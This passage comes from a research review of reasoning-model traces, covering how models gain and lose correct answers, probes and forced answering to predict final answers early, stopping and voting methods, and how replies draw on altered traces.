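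Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, used forced answering but checked much less often. They sampled eight traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for each of 367 harder MATH-500 problems and forced an answer every 512 tokens. A trace counted as a loss if it had a right answer within the first 2,048 tokens and ended wrong. Of the 2,936 traces, 100 were losses. On a smaller set of 240 traces, checking every 256 tokens instead of every 512 raised the number of losses detected from 5 to 7.

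| Study | Model and problems | How the study looked for a right answer | Share of all traces | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Rong and Lin | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | Forced every 512 tokens, up to 2,048 | 3.4% | – |
| Zhou, Rong and Lin | Same model, OlympiadBench | Same | 3.8% | about 7% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Same model, MATH-500 | In the written trace | 3.8% | 26% |
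| Lotfi and colleagues | Same model at 3 bits, MATH-500 | In the written trace | 27.8% | 52% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | InternS1, 2025 AIME | Forced after every line | 33.3% | about 55% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3, 2025 AIME | Forced after every line | 33.3% | 80% |

The two methods give nearly the same rate on MATH-500 for the same model at full precision. The much higher AIME figures come from other models, harder problems and far more frequent checks, and the studies don't show how much each contributes.

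These rates are compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that over 90% of reflections leave the answer unchanged. In Lotfi and colleagues' full-precision test, the model lost a right answer in 19 of 500 traces. If each trace contained six reflections and each loss happened in a single reflection, the losses would have occurred in only 19 of 3,000 reflections, or 0.6%. But the model made only 72 errors, so the 19 losses still account for 26% of them.

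Losses are also concentrated in a few problems. Zhou, Rong and Lin took 379 points at which R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, when forced to answer, first gave the right answer, and sampled four new continuations from each. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended with a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the right one, compared with 98.0% at the other points. The model seems to lose a right answer easily on these problems, perhaps because it had partly guessed it.

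### Why accuracy falls among long traces

Researchers often plot the accuracy of the traces still running at each length, and the curve falls. This can happen even if no trace changes its answer. Suppose four traces are still running at 2,000 tokens, and three have the right answer. Two of those three then finish, leaving one right and one wrong, so accuracy falls from 75% to 50%.

Zhou, Rong and Lin separate the two effects:

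change in accuracy = change in the answers of traces that keep running + effect of other traces finishing

Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points among the traces that kept running, but other traces, which were more often right, finished and left the group, lowering its accuracy by 16.8 points. For the 7-billion-parameter version, these two effects were +20.0 and −24.4 points. Traces that kept running became more accurate in all six models tested, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters.

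Harder problems lead to longer traces, which weakens one of the supporting results from Zhou, Ling and colleagues. When R1-32B chose its own length, it was right in 71.9% of traces under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% of those over 12,000, but that gap could exist even if the extra reasoning did no harm. Difficulty doesn't explain the small drop they found after 12,000 tokens when they added "Wait", since every problem stayed in that comparison.

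### Changes of approach and uncertainty

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied a larger kind of change, in which the model gives up its plan partway through. They counted a shift only if the trace contained a phrase such as "wait" or "hold on" and GPT-4o confirmed that the model had really revised its approach. For mathematics, they collected 320,000 traces on 500 problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B at different stages of reinforcement learning. Only 2.65% contained a shift. Traces with a shift were right 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% of those without one.

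Part of this gap arises because models change their approach more often on problems they can't solve. Comparing traces on the same problem reduces the gap from 18.3 to 8.3 points. *Know When to Stop* (2026) also reports that explicit switches of strategy are 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces as in right ones, but this doesn't show that the switches caused the errors.

The two researchers then asked whether spontaneous shifts help when the model is uncertain, and found that they don't reliably help. They measured uncertainty by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Among the least uncertain 80% of mathematics traces, those with a shift were right 22.9 percentage points less often. Among the most uncertain 20%, the gap was 7.4 points, and there was no clear effect once the researchers accounted for which problem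 the model was solving.

By contrast, Nyandwi and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B traces with self-correction were right more often than other traces on the same question. Self-correction is probably a broader category, since it can include fixing one step without changing the plan. Qwen3-4B is also much better at reasoning than Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved only 35% of the mathematics problems even after training.

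Asking for a second attempt worked better than waiting for a spontaneous shift. Running the model again with an added instruction to reconsider and think step by step raised accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the gain was larger when the model had been uncertain the first time. Of the 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

However, the second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong first answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy improved because about two thirds of the first answers were wrong. With the same two rates, a second attempt would lower a model's accuracy from 85% to about 69%. A stronger model would probably have better rates, but it would also have more right answers to lose.

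### Stopping before the answer is lost

If a model is likely to abandon a right answer, it might help to stop it in time. Whether this pays off depends on two probabilities at the same point in the trace:

gain from stopping = P(right if the model answers now) − P(right if it continues)

Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of reaching the correct answer if they continue. If stopped now, the first would be correct 75% of the time and the second 25%. Stopping would raise accuracy on the first trace and lower it on the second, so a probe that predicts only whether a trace will end with the correct answer isn't enough to decide when to stop.

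Zhou, Rong and Lin used the known answers to choose the best checkpoint in each trace, which gives the highest accuracy that any stopping method could reach with those checkpoints. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (110 traces) and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model (80 traces). Caldarella and colleagues checked after every line and calculated a much larger possible gain for Qwen3 on the AIME, from 58.3% to 91.7%, but this includes every answer that was correct by chance.

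The LessWrong post *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer* describes an attempt to do this with probes, using Google's Gemma 4-12b-it on 1,198 multiple-choice questions from several academic subjects. The model lost a right answer on 179 questions (14.9%), or on 52 (4.3%) by a stricter count. When it retried the questions where it had lost the right answer, starting from scratch, it lost the answer again in 46.8% of cases. In about a quarter of cases it did so after giving the right answer a probability above 0.9, which makes it less likely that the right answer was just a guess.

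The experimenters trained probes on the model's activations at nine points in each trace and stopped the model when a probe signaled. The most useful probe was meant to detect points where the current answer was right and the final one would be wrong. At best, stopping raised accuracy by 5.2% on the questions with a loss and by 8.3% on those that met the stricter count. If the first figure held for all 179 questions, stopping early would save about 9 of the 1,198, minus any that the model would have answered correctly only by continuing.

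Simple stopping rules can reduce accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image models' reasoning once the forced answer had stayed the same for five lines. This roughly halved the length of the traces, but average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. With a two-line rule, it fell to 63.2%.

A forced answer can also change even when the model will go on to give the right final answer. At 90 points where R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had the right answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a false statement that it had made an error and that the answer was some wrong number. Answers forced immediately afterward were right only 32.2% of the time. When the model continued, 93.6% of its final answers were right, close to the 94.4% without the inserted statement. Stopping the model as soon as its answer seemed to change would have prevented most of these recoveries.

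### Taking the most common answer

Researchers can collect answers from many points in a trace and take the most common one, instead of choosing when to stop. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) generate a complete trace and split it at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They cut the trace at the end of each piece and let the model continue from there to a new answer. They break ties by taking the answer that appeared first.

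Suppose the model's original trace on the counting problem ends with 53, and the continuations from seven points give 53, 47, 47, 47, 53, 47 and 53. The most common answer is 47, so the vote corrects the error. Voting helps here if the model usually notices the overlap but happened to go wrong near the end of the original trace. If the model discovers the overlap late, the answers might instead be 53, 53, 53, 53, 53, 47, 47, 47. The last answer is then right, but the vote selects the earlier wrong answer, 53.

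The model can still discover the overlap when it continues from an early point. In the second sequence, let *c* be the probability that a continuation from one of the first five points ends in 47, and assume that the last three always do. The expected number of votes for 47 is then 5*c* + 3, which is more than half of the eight votes when *c* is greater than 0.2, so even a modest chance of fixing the mistake is usually enough. Forced answers give the model almost no chance to fix it. This may be why voting over forced answers did badly in Zhou, Rong and Lin's tests, with 71.8% accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model compared with 77.3% for the last answer.

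Hammoud and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have 30 problems each. The largest gains were 13.33 points (four problems) in 2024 and 10 points (three problems) in 2025. Accuracy improved or stayed the same for most combinations of model and method, but one model lost 6.66 points and another lost 3.33. The researchers state that they never saw the vote replace a correct last answer with a wrong one, but these drops contradict that.

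Some of the gains may come from additional reasoning. Each run could generate up to 8,192 new tokens, and a continuation from a late point could add that many to the text it started from. QwQ-32B, one of the models in the study, averaged about 15,300 tokens on AIME problems in Lotfi and colleagues' tests, so the limit probably cut off many of the original traces before they reached an answer.

Continuations can also help identify which answers to trust in an ordinary vote over separate traces. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after 75% of its length and had the model generate the rest again. On the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-120b reached the same answer again in 95.5% of cases when the original answer was right and 61.7% when it was wrong. Their method therefore gives more weight to answers that the model reaches again.

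With only two possible answers, let *p* be the share of traces that are right, *r_C* the rate at which right answers come back and *r_W* the rate for wrong ones. If an answer doesn't come back, each of the two answers gets one equal vote and they cancel out. With many traces, the right answer therefore wins if

*p* × *r_C* > (1 − *p*) × *r_W*, or *p* > *r_W* / (*r_C* + *r_W*)

An ordinary vote needs more than half of the traces to be right, but with the rates for gpt-oss-120b, the method of Iwase and colleagues needs only 39%. Across five models and four sets of mathematics and science problems, it typically matched the best accuracy of an ordinary vote with 4.6 times fewer tokens. It can still fail when a wrong answer recurs as reliably as the right one, as would happen if the model overlooked the overlap every time.

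## When the answer is settled

In many traces, the answer stops changing long before the end. In the invented trace on the counting problem, for example, the forced answer is 47 from step 5 on. Several studies from 2026 measure how early researchers can predict the submitted answer, and some also examine why the model keeps reasoning after that point.

### Reading the answer before the text gives it

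Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting, from only the beginning of a trace, which option a model will submit. They trained a probe on activations from all the tokens so far, forced the model to answer, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text. They told Gemini not to solve the question but to name the option the first model seemed to be leaning toward, or to make no prediction if the text gave no clear sign.

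They tested the May 2025 version of R1 and gpt-oss-120b on four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning. On R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the best probe predicted the model's final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A probe trained on random answers reached 28%, close to chance, so the best probe was probably reading information from the activations, not solving the questions itself.

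On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, and the reader matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three were much less accurate at the start and improved more gradually. The paper calls reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but writes as if it were still deciding. One MMLU question is about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

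To put a number on this, the researchers compared how fast the two predictions improve:

performativity rate = | slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the reader's accuracy |

They smoothed the two accuracy curves, computed their slopes at every 5% of the trace and averaged the differences between the slopes. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 97% over the whole trace and the reader's from 40% to 95%. The average slopes are 0.12 and 0.55, so the rate is 0.43. The rate would be 0 if both accuracies rose equally fast.

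| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answers compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, R1's text revealed the answer about as fast as its activations did, while gpt-oss-120b's text lagged somewhat. The rate compares only how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rise, so it would also be 0 if the probe stayed 30 points ahead throughout. The reader was also told to make no prediction when in doubt, which affects the result by lowering its accuracy early in the trace.

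The final answer tended to be predictable earlier in the traces of larger models. On MMLU, the probe's average accuracy was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, 64% at 7 billion parameters, 72% at 14 billion, 73% at 32 billion and 88% for R1 itself. For the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose mainly in the second half of the trace. Larger models can probably answer more of the questions without reasoning. Size may not be the only cause of the difference, since the distilled models are also different networks from R1, and many of the probes for the two largest distilled models failed to train properly.

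### Backtracking and confidence

Signs of doubt were less common in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high, which suggests that they are not only a habit of style. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces by R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These traces had 2.0 marked steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

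The doubts therefore reflect internal uncertainty to some extent. But the paper's abstract says they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, which is strong wording for a twofold difference.

It is less clear whether reconsiderations closely follow jumps in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps after a jump as at other times, but it showed no such pattern on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, doubts were less common after a jump. The results also changed with the length of the window. Within a single trace, the text and the probe's prediction can change at about the same time. On a question about the output of a line of Python code, R1 favored the answer for Python 2 until step 38, when it considered how Python 3 differs, and both then changed.

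The researchers also used the probe to end traces early. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA. In these tests the probe itself supplied the answer by picking one of four letters. It could not do that on a typical mathematics problem, where the answer might be any number or expression.

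### Answer trajectories on different tasks

Datta and colleagues made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning, a method that also works for questions that aren't multiple-choice. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Both figures are averages over four very different tasks. In one, the model only has to choose a software tool from a list, and its choice almost never changes.

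| Task | Answer never changes | Changes per trace | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 0.02 | 57% |
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 0.61 | 43% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Numerical answer | 23.5% | 1.64 | 52% |

The last column apparently covers only traces in which the answer changed, since a trace where it never changed would count as 100%. On numerical questions, which are closest to the subject here, the answer changed at least once in about three quarters of the traces. The reasoning therefore usually affected the answer, although about half of it came after the last change.

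These figures come from smoothed trajectories. Here is an invented trajectory for the counting problem, smoothed so that a new answer counts only from its third appearance in a row:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 53 | 53 | 47 | 53 | 53 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Smoothed answer | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 47 | 47 |

The raw trajectory changes three times and the smoothed one changes once. Smoothing removes the brief flip at step 2 but makes the real change appear two steps late. Smoothing matters most when a flip occurs near the end of a trace, because the flip would otherwise count as the last change. For Qwen3-4B on numerical questions, smoothing reduced the average number of changes from 7.15 to 1.64.

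For the numerical test, Datta and colleagues used only questions whose correct answer is a single token, and at each step they recorded only the most probable token. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, the test would not detect a change from 53 to 57.

They also trained a probe to detect when the forced answer already matched the final one. On the numerical questions, using the probe could cut Qwen3-4B's token use by 41% while lowering accuracy by 2.6 points, but cutting it by 52% lowered accuracy by 9.0 points.

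### Whether a predictable answer is a decision

A probe may predict the submitted answer without detecting whether the model has decided on it. If a model is about to write "47", its activations must contain what it needs to produce that number, whether or not the model will keep 47 as its answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated being about to name an answer from having decided on it. They gave Qwen3.5-4B invented logic puzzles with several candidates and asked it to write out its reasoning, with its separate thinking mode off. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one.

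A probe trained to predict the candidate that the model would name next was right 96.6% of the time, where chance was 23.4%. A probe trained to predict the model's final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, barely above chance (18.6%). A probe could reliably identify the final answer only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. Its accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

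Han and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU. They tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on, using a probe that covered the whole trace so far, and it predicted the final answer much better than the next option the model would mention. The model, the task and the probe all differed between the two tests, so it isn't clear which reversed the result. The MMLU test resembles the one by Boppana and colleagues and supports their finding for MMLU. The first test suggests that on problems requiring several steps, a probe may detect only the next thing the model will write.

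Another way to test for a decision is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) did this with five ordinary language models of up to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. A probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer well on three of four tasks, with most scores above 0.9 (guessing would score 0.5). It scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning generally helped the models most.

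They then shifted the activations in the direction the probe had found. This flipped more answers than equally large shifts in unrelated directions. They applied the shift at every token the model wrote, so the experiment shows that this direction influences the answer, but not that the model had decided before it began writing. Both kinds of shift flipped few answers in a reasoning model they also tested.

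A model may also revise an early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with misleading reasoning on questions about anachronisms, every model changed over half of its answers, even though it could answer these questions without reasoning.

### What forced answering does to a model

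A model forced to answer before it has chosen to stop may keep reasoning. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the end-of-thinking marker at points chosen by two existing stopping rules and let the model write its reply. Some models often continued to reason in the reply, wrote "Wait", corrected themselves and later produced a second marker. QwQ-32B did this in 34% of cases under one rule and 23% under the other, and in 50% and 43% on the 2024 AIME. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did it in 16% and 28% of cases, and two other models in fewer than 3%.

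In the traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B that the researchers examined most closely, a second marker never appeared when the model had written the first one itself. When the researchers had inserted the first marker, a second became more common the more reasoning the insertion had cut off. Increasing the attention to the inserted marker made the model resume reasoning less often. But in the 99 cases from MATH-500 where it had resumed, this lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%, so some of the resumed reasoning was evidently still needed.

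In studies of answer trajectories, the opening words researchers add after the marker keep the model from resuming its reasoning, so its answer may be a guess based on a half-finished calculation. Boppana and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models distilled from R1. In the second half of the traces, forced answers predicted the submitted option less well than earlier, while the probe showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that a forced answer may rely too much on whatever the model is calculating at that moment.

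### Regenerating the end of a trace

Regenerating the rest of a trace avoids this problem, since the model can finish its reasoning. In the strongest form of prefix consistency, the voting method of Iwase and colleagues that regenerates the last quarter of each trace, an answer that appears in both versions gets a weight of 1, and an answer that appears in only one of them gets (1/2)³ = 1/8. Suppose a model writes five traces for the counting problem:

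| Trace | Original answer | Regenerated answer | Weight for 53 | Weight for 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 47 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 53 | 47 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 53 | 53 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 47 | 47 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 47 | 47 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 1.25 | 2.25 |

An ordinary vote over the original answers would choose 53 by three to two, but the weighted vote chooses 47.

The same measurements indicate how settled an answer is late in a trace. On the February 2026 problems of HMMT, a high-school competition run by Harvard and MIT students, gpt-oss-120b reached the same answer again in 87.8% of cases when the answer was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. For Ministral3-14B on the 2025 AIME, the figures were 77.3% and 26.1%. In these tests, most wrong answers could still change in the last quarter of the trace. The averages include only problems that the model solved some of the time, so answers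 are probably more stable on other problems.

### Competition mathematics

*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on harder mathematics. Lorup forced Qwen3.5-9B to answer every 2,048 tokens and called an answer fixed from the point where every later forced answer matched the final one. On 1,276 hard problems, 54% of the thinking tokens came after that point, compared with 64% on an easier and broader set.

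The model also settled on wrong answers early. On the hard set, 65% of the tokens in traces that ended with a right answer came after the answer was fixed, compared with 59% in traces that ended with a wrong one. In both cases the model typically reached its final answer before the halfway point, then kept checking it without changing it. It rarely stated the answer explicitly at that point. In a search for statements such as "the answer is", only 5% to 11% of the tokens came after the first one that the model did not later change.

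Only 279 of the hard problems came from competitions such as the AIME and HMMT. On 124 of these, the trace was cut off at the limit of 32,000 tokens. In cut-off traces, only 36% of tokens came after the answer was fixed, so the share for competition problems is probably below 54%. When Lorup let all 213 cut-off traces on the hard set continue to 80,000 tokens, the model solved 32 more problems.

Datta and colleagues also found less surplus reasoning on the 2026 AIME than on most of their other tasks. The answer changed in 73% of traces, and only 16% of the tokens (33% with smoothing) came after the last change. These percentages would fit a sample of 11 or 22 problems, so they are rough.

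Such figures use the final answer to find the point where it was fixed, but a stopping rule has to work without the final answer. When Lorup stopped Qwen3.5-9B as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 64.0% on the hard set, but by only 2.4 points on the easier set. In the invented trace, the first five forced answers are all 53, so this rule would submit 53 before the trace gets to the overlap.

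Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, based a rule on the kinds of steps a model writes. In successful traces by three open-weight models, the first correct forced answer came on average within the first third of the steps. Before that point, the models often restated the problem or recalled definitions. Afterward, they wrote more checks and conclusions. The rule therefore tracks

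*R* = restating and recalling steps / (restating and recalling steps + checking and concluding steps)

The rule stops the model once *R* has stayed below a threshold for five steps. With 12 steps of the first kind and 3 of the second, *R* is 0.8, and after 9 more checks it falls to 0.5. On standard tests, the rule saved 20% to 50% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. In Belkhiter and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell by 4% to 14% on BeyondAIME, a set of harder competition problems, and by 1.8% to 5.5% on IMO AnswerBench, which is based on olympiad problems. None of these studies measured when the strongest closed models of late 2026 settle on an answer.

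### When the model ends its reasoning

*SyncThink* (2026) tracks how the end-of-thinking marker ranks among the possible next tokens. The marker ranks between roughly 100th and 1,000th in the middle of a trace and climbs steadily to first near the end. On a collection of reasoning tasks, it stayed near 1,000th even after the model had effectively solved the problem. *SyncThink* interprets this as a lack of confidence, but the marker would also be improbable in the middle of any sentence or calculation, however sure the model was.

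The text just before the marker may be a better clue. Koh and colleagues found that models often write the answer in a box, the format the prompt asks for, right before they end their reasoning on their own. Inserted markers seldom followed a boxed answer, but the second markers the models then produced often did. This suggests that a model usually stops after writing a conclusion, which can be long after the point where it would have given the same answer if forced to.

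Training may explain some of the delay, because a reward based only on the submitted answer doesn't discourage repeated confirmations. *Know When to Stop* tests a method that assigns separate credit to the passage leading to each candidate answer. The credit is negative if the candidate is wrong and positive if it is right, but the positive credit shrinks with each repeated confirmation. With one training algorithm, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 58.1% to 59.5%, although its accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 50.3% to 47.5%.

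Lorup changed the stopping point more directly by training Qwen3.5-9B mainly on its own shortest correct traces. On 8,983 new problems, the trained model used 34% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.2% before training. In the traces where Lorup could locate the savings, 86% of the thinking tokens saved came after the answer was fixed, so the model could skip much of its late checking with little loss of accuracy. The loss was larger on the longest problems. With a limit of 80,000 tokens, the trained model solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original, and 15 of those 25 were in competition mathematics.

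## How the submitted answer is drawn from the trace

After the trace ends, the model writes its reply, which usually gives the last candidate answer in the trace. The model could instead go back to an earlier candidate or solve the problem again. Most of what researchers know about these exceptions comes from experiments in which they altered the trace.

### How often the trace and the reply agree

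Kang and colleagues made training sets by cutting traces at a candidate answer. The reply differed from that candidate in under 0.5% of cases, but they had chosen only traces that ended with the right answer, so there was rarely an error to correct.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* compares traces and replies whether or not the answer was right. It covers Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from R1. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, the results were:

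| Trace and reply | Qwen3-4B | R1-distilled, 8 billion | R1-distilled, 14 billion | R1-distilled, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 95.8% | 81.8% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| Both wrong | 3.9% | 15.6% | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Trace right, reply wrong | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Trace wrong, reply right | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

On MATH-500, the trace and the reply disagreed on at most 0.4% of problems (two out of 500). A small language model judged the traces and replies, so some of these disagreements may be labeling errors.

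The last row gives shares of all problems, most of which had no error to correct. When the trace was wrong, the 8-billion-parameter model's reply was right in about 11% of cases (1.9/(15.6 + 1.9)). For the other three models, the share was between 5% and 9%.

### Attention from the reply to the trace

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, examined which parts of the trace a model attends to while it writes the reply. For each token *i* of the reply, they computed the average position of its attention:

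*y_i* = Σ_*j* *t_j* × *w_ij*

Here *t_j* is the position of trace token *j*, from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end, and *w_ij* is the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to token *j*. Because *y_i* is an average, it can fall at a position that gets none of the attention. If half of token *i*'s attention goes to a point a quarter of the way through the trace and half to a point three quarters through, *y_i* is 0.5.

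The study covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. In correct solutions, the average position of attention moved steadily forward through the trace, so the beginning of the reply drew mostly on early parts and the end on later parts. Attention also kept returning to a few key passages, such as the problem's conditions, the plan and the conclusion. In most wrong solutions, attention was scattered and its average position did not move forward.

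Three people checked 200 solutions by R1-Distill-Llama-8B for the orderly pattern. They agreed on 197 of them, and found the pattern in 159 of the 171 right solutions and 3 of the 26 wrong ones. In a second sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, they found it in 48 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the model is certain of its solution. A simpler explanation is that right solutions tend to have tidy traces. When a reply summarizes a tidy trace, it goes through the steps in order, and the model's attention moves through them in the same order. A long trace full of contradictions has no such order. The pattern could therefore accompany right answers without causing them. The table above includes the same 8-billion-parameter model, and about 96% of that model's wrong replies came after a trace that was already wrong.

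The researchers changed the model's activations to test whether better reading improves accuracy. They first scored each solution, partly by the correlation between a token's position in the reply and its *y_i*. For five evenly spaced reply tokens with average positions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation is 0.99. For positions of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, it is −0.14. The score also measured whether attention went to passages that a language model had labeled useful or misleading.

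They kept the 80% of right solutions with the highest attention scores and the 80% of wrong solutions with the lowest. They then subtracted the average activations of the wrong solutions they had kept from those of the right ones, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations while it was writing, a technique called steering. This raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 85.8% to 88.4%, the largest gain on the three main problem sets. A direction based only on right and wrong solutions, without the attention scores, gave 87.5%, so the scores added 0.9 points.

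Most of the gain seems to come from changes to the trace. With a simpler version of the method, steering both the trace and the reply gave 88.1%, while steering only the reply gave 86.6%. This would be expected if most wrong replies follow wrong traces, since the model can't correct a wrong trace by reading it more accurately.

In one unusual case, the same model reached the right answer in its trace and then gave a wrong reply. In the problem, Grady has 20 red and 15 blue cubes and gives Gage 2/5 of the red and 1/3 of the blue. The task is to find Gage's total if "Gage had 10 red numbered cubes and 12 blue numbered cubes". The total is 10 + 12 + 8 + 5 = 35 if Gage had those cubes before the gift, or 22 if they include the gift.

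The model went back and forth between these readings and arrived at 22 several times. Near the end it settled on 35, partly because the fractions would otherwise serve no purpose, and it closed the trace with that answer. But in the reply, the model wrote that Gage has 10 red and 12 blue cubes after the gift, which is the reading it had just rejected. The model's attention was spread widely over the trace and did not move forward. The number 22 also appears much more often than 35 in this trace, which may have made it easier for the model to return to the rejected reading.

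### Altering the result at the end

If the model copied the last result in the trace, changing that result would change the submitted answer. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct traces by R1 and changed one or more digits in the results at the end of its calculations, leaving the preceding steps unchanged. They then gave the question and the altered trace to several reasoning models, with the words "Below is your previous thought."

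In one example, R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 and got 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed the last 8 in 388 to a 9. R1 then worked through the multiplication again and correctly reached the final step, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082, but gave the altered value, 159,973,389,714,262, as the sum.

The study measures how much of the change a model adopts:

compromising rate = *D* / (2*D* − *M*)

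*D* is the number of altered digits and *M* is the number of those that appear in the model's new answer. When only one digit is altered, the rate is 1 if the model adopts it and 0.5 if it doesn't. On word problems with one altered digit, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1, so they adopted the altered digit every time. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67, which means it adopted the digit about one time in three, and o3-mini averaged 0.5, which means it never did.

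These results come from only six word problems, and R1 stopped without a final answer on three of them. On the other three, its reasoning time fell from 80, 74 and 150 seconds to 15, 18 and 14 seconds when it had the altered trace. R1 apparently did little more than quickly check the result it was given. However, o3-mini took longer than before.

A warning that the earlier thinking might be wrong reduced R1's rate only to 0.83. The rate fell to 0.5 when the researchers made the output begin by stating that the previous thinking was incorrect. Models caught the change more often when more digits were altered. On addition problems, removing self-reflection from the altered trace lowered the average rate from 0.875 to 0.5. This suggests that reflective text around a wrong result can make it more persuasive, although the sample is small.

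Cui and colleagues put the altered trace in the prompt, so the models wrote new reasoning before they answered. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the step from trace to reply more directly. They changed the conclusion inside the trace, closed the trace and had the model write the reply, either answering at once or with the option to explain first. The table shows how often six open-weight models submitted the altered conclusion when the researchers gave no justification for it. The science questions are from GPQA-Diamond and the factual ones from MMLU.

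| Model | Science, answer at once | Science, explanation first | Facts, answer at once | Facts, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77% | 23% | 98% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72% | 41% | 95% | 75% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 47% | 24% | 58% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | 17% | 71% | 74% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24% | 15% | 37% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | 12% | 17% | 13% | 10% |

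On the science questions, every model except QwQ-32B followed the altered conclusion less often when it could explain before answering. The explanation can therefore contain new reasoning that changes the answer. Explaining first made little difference for the larger models on factual questions, where there is less to work out.

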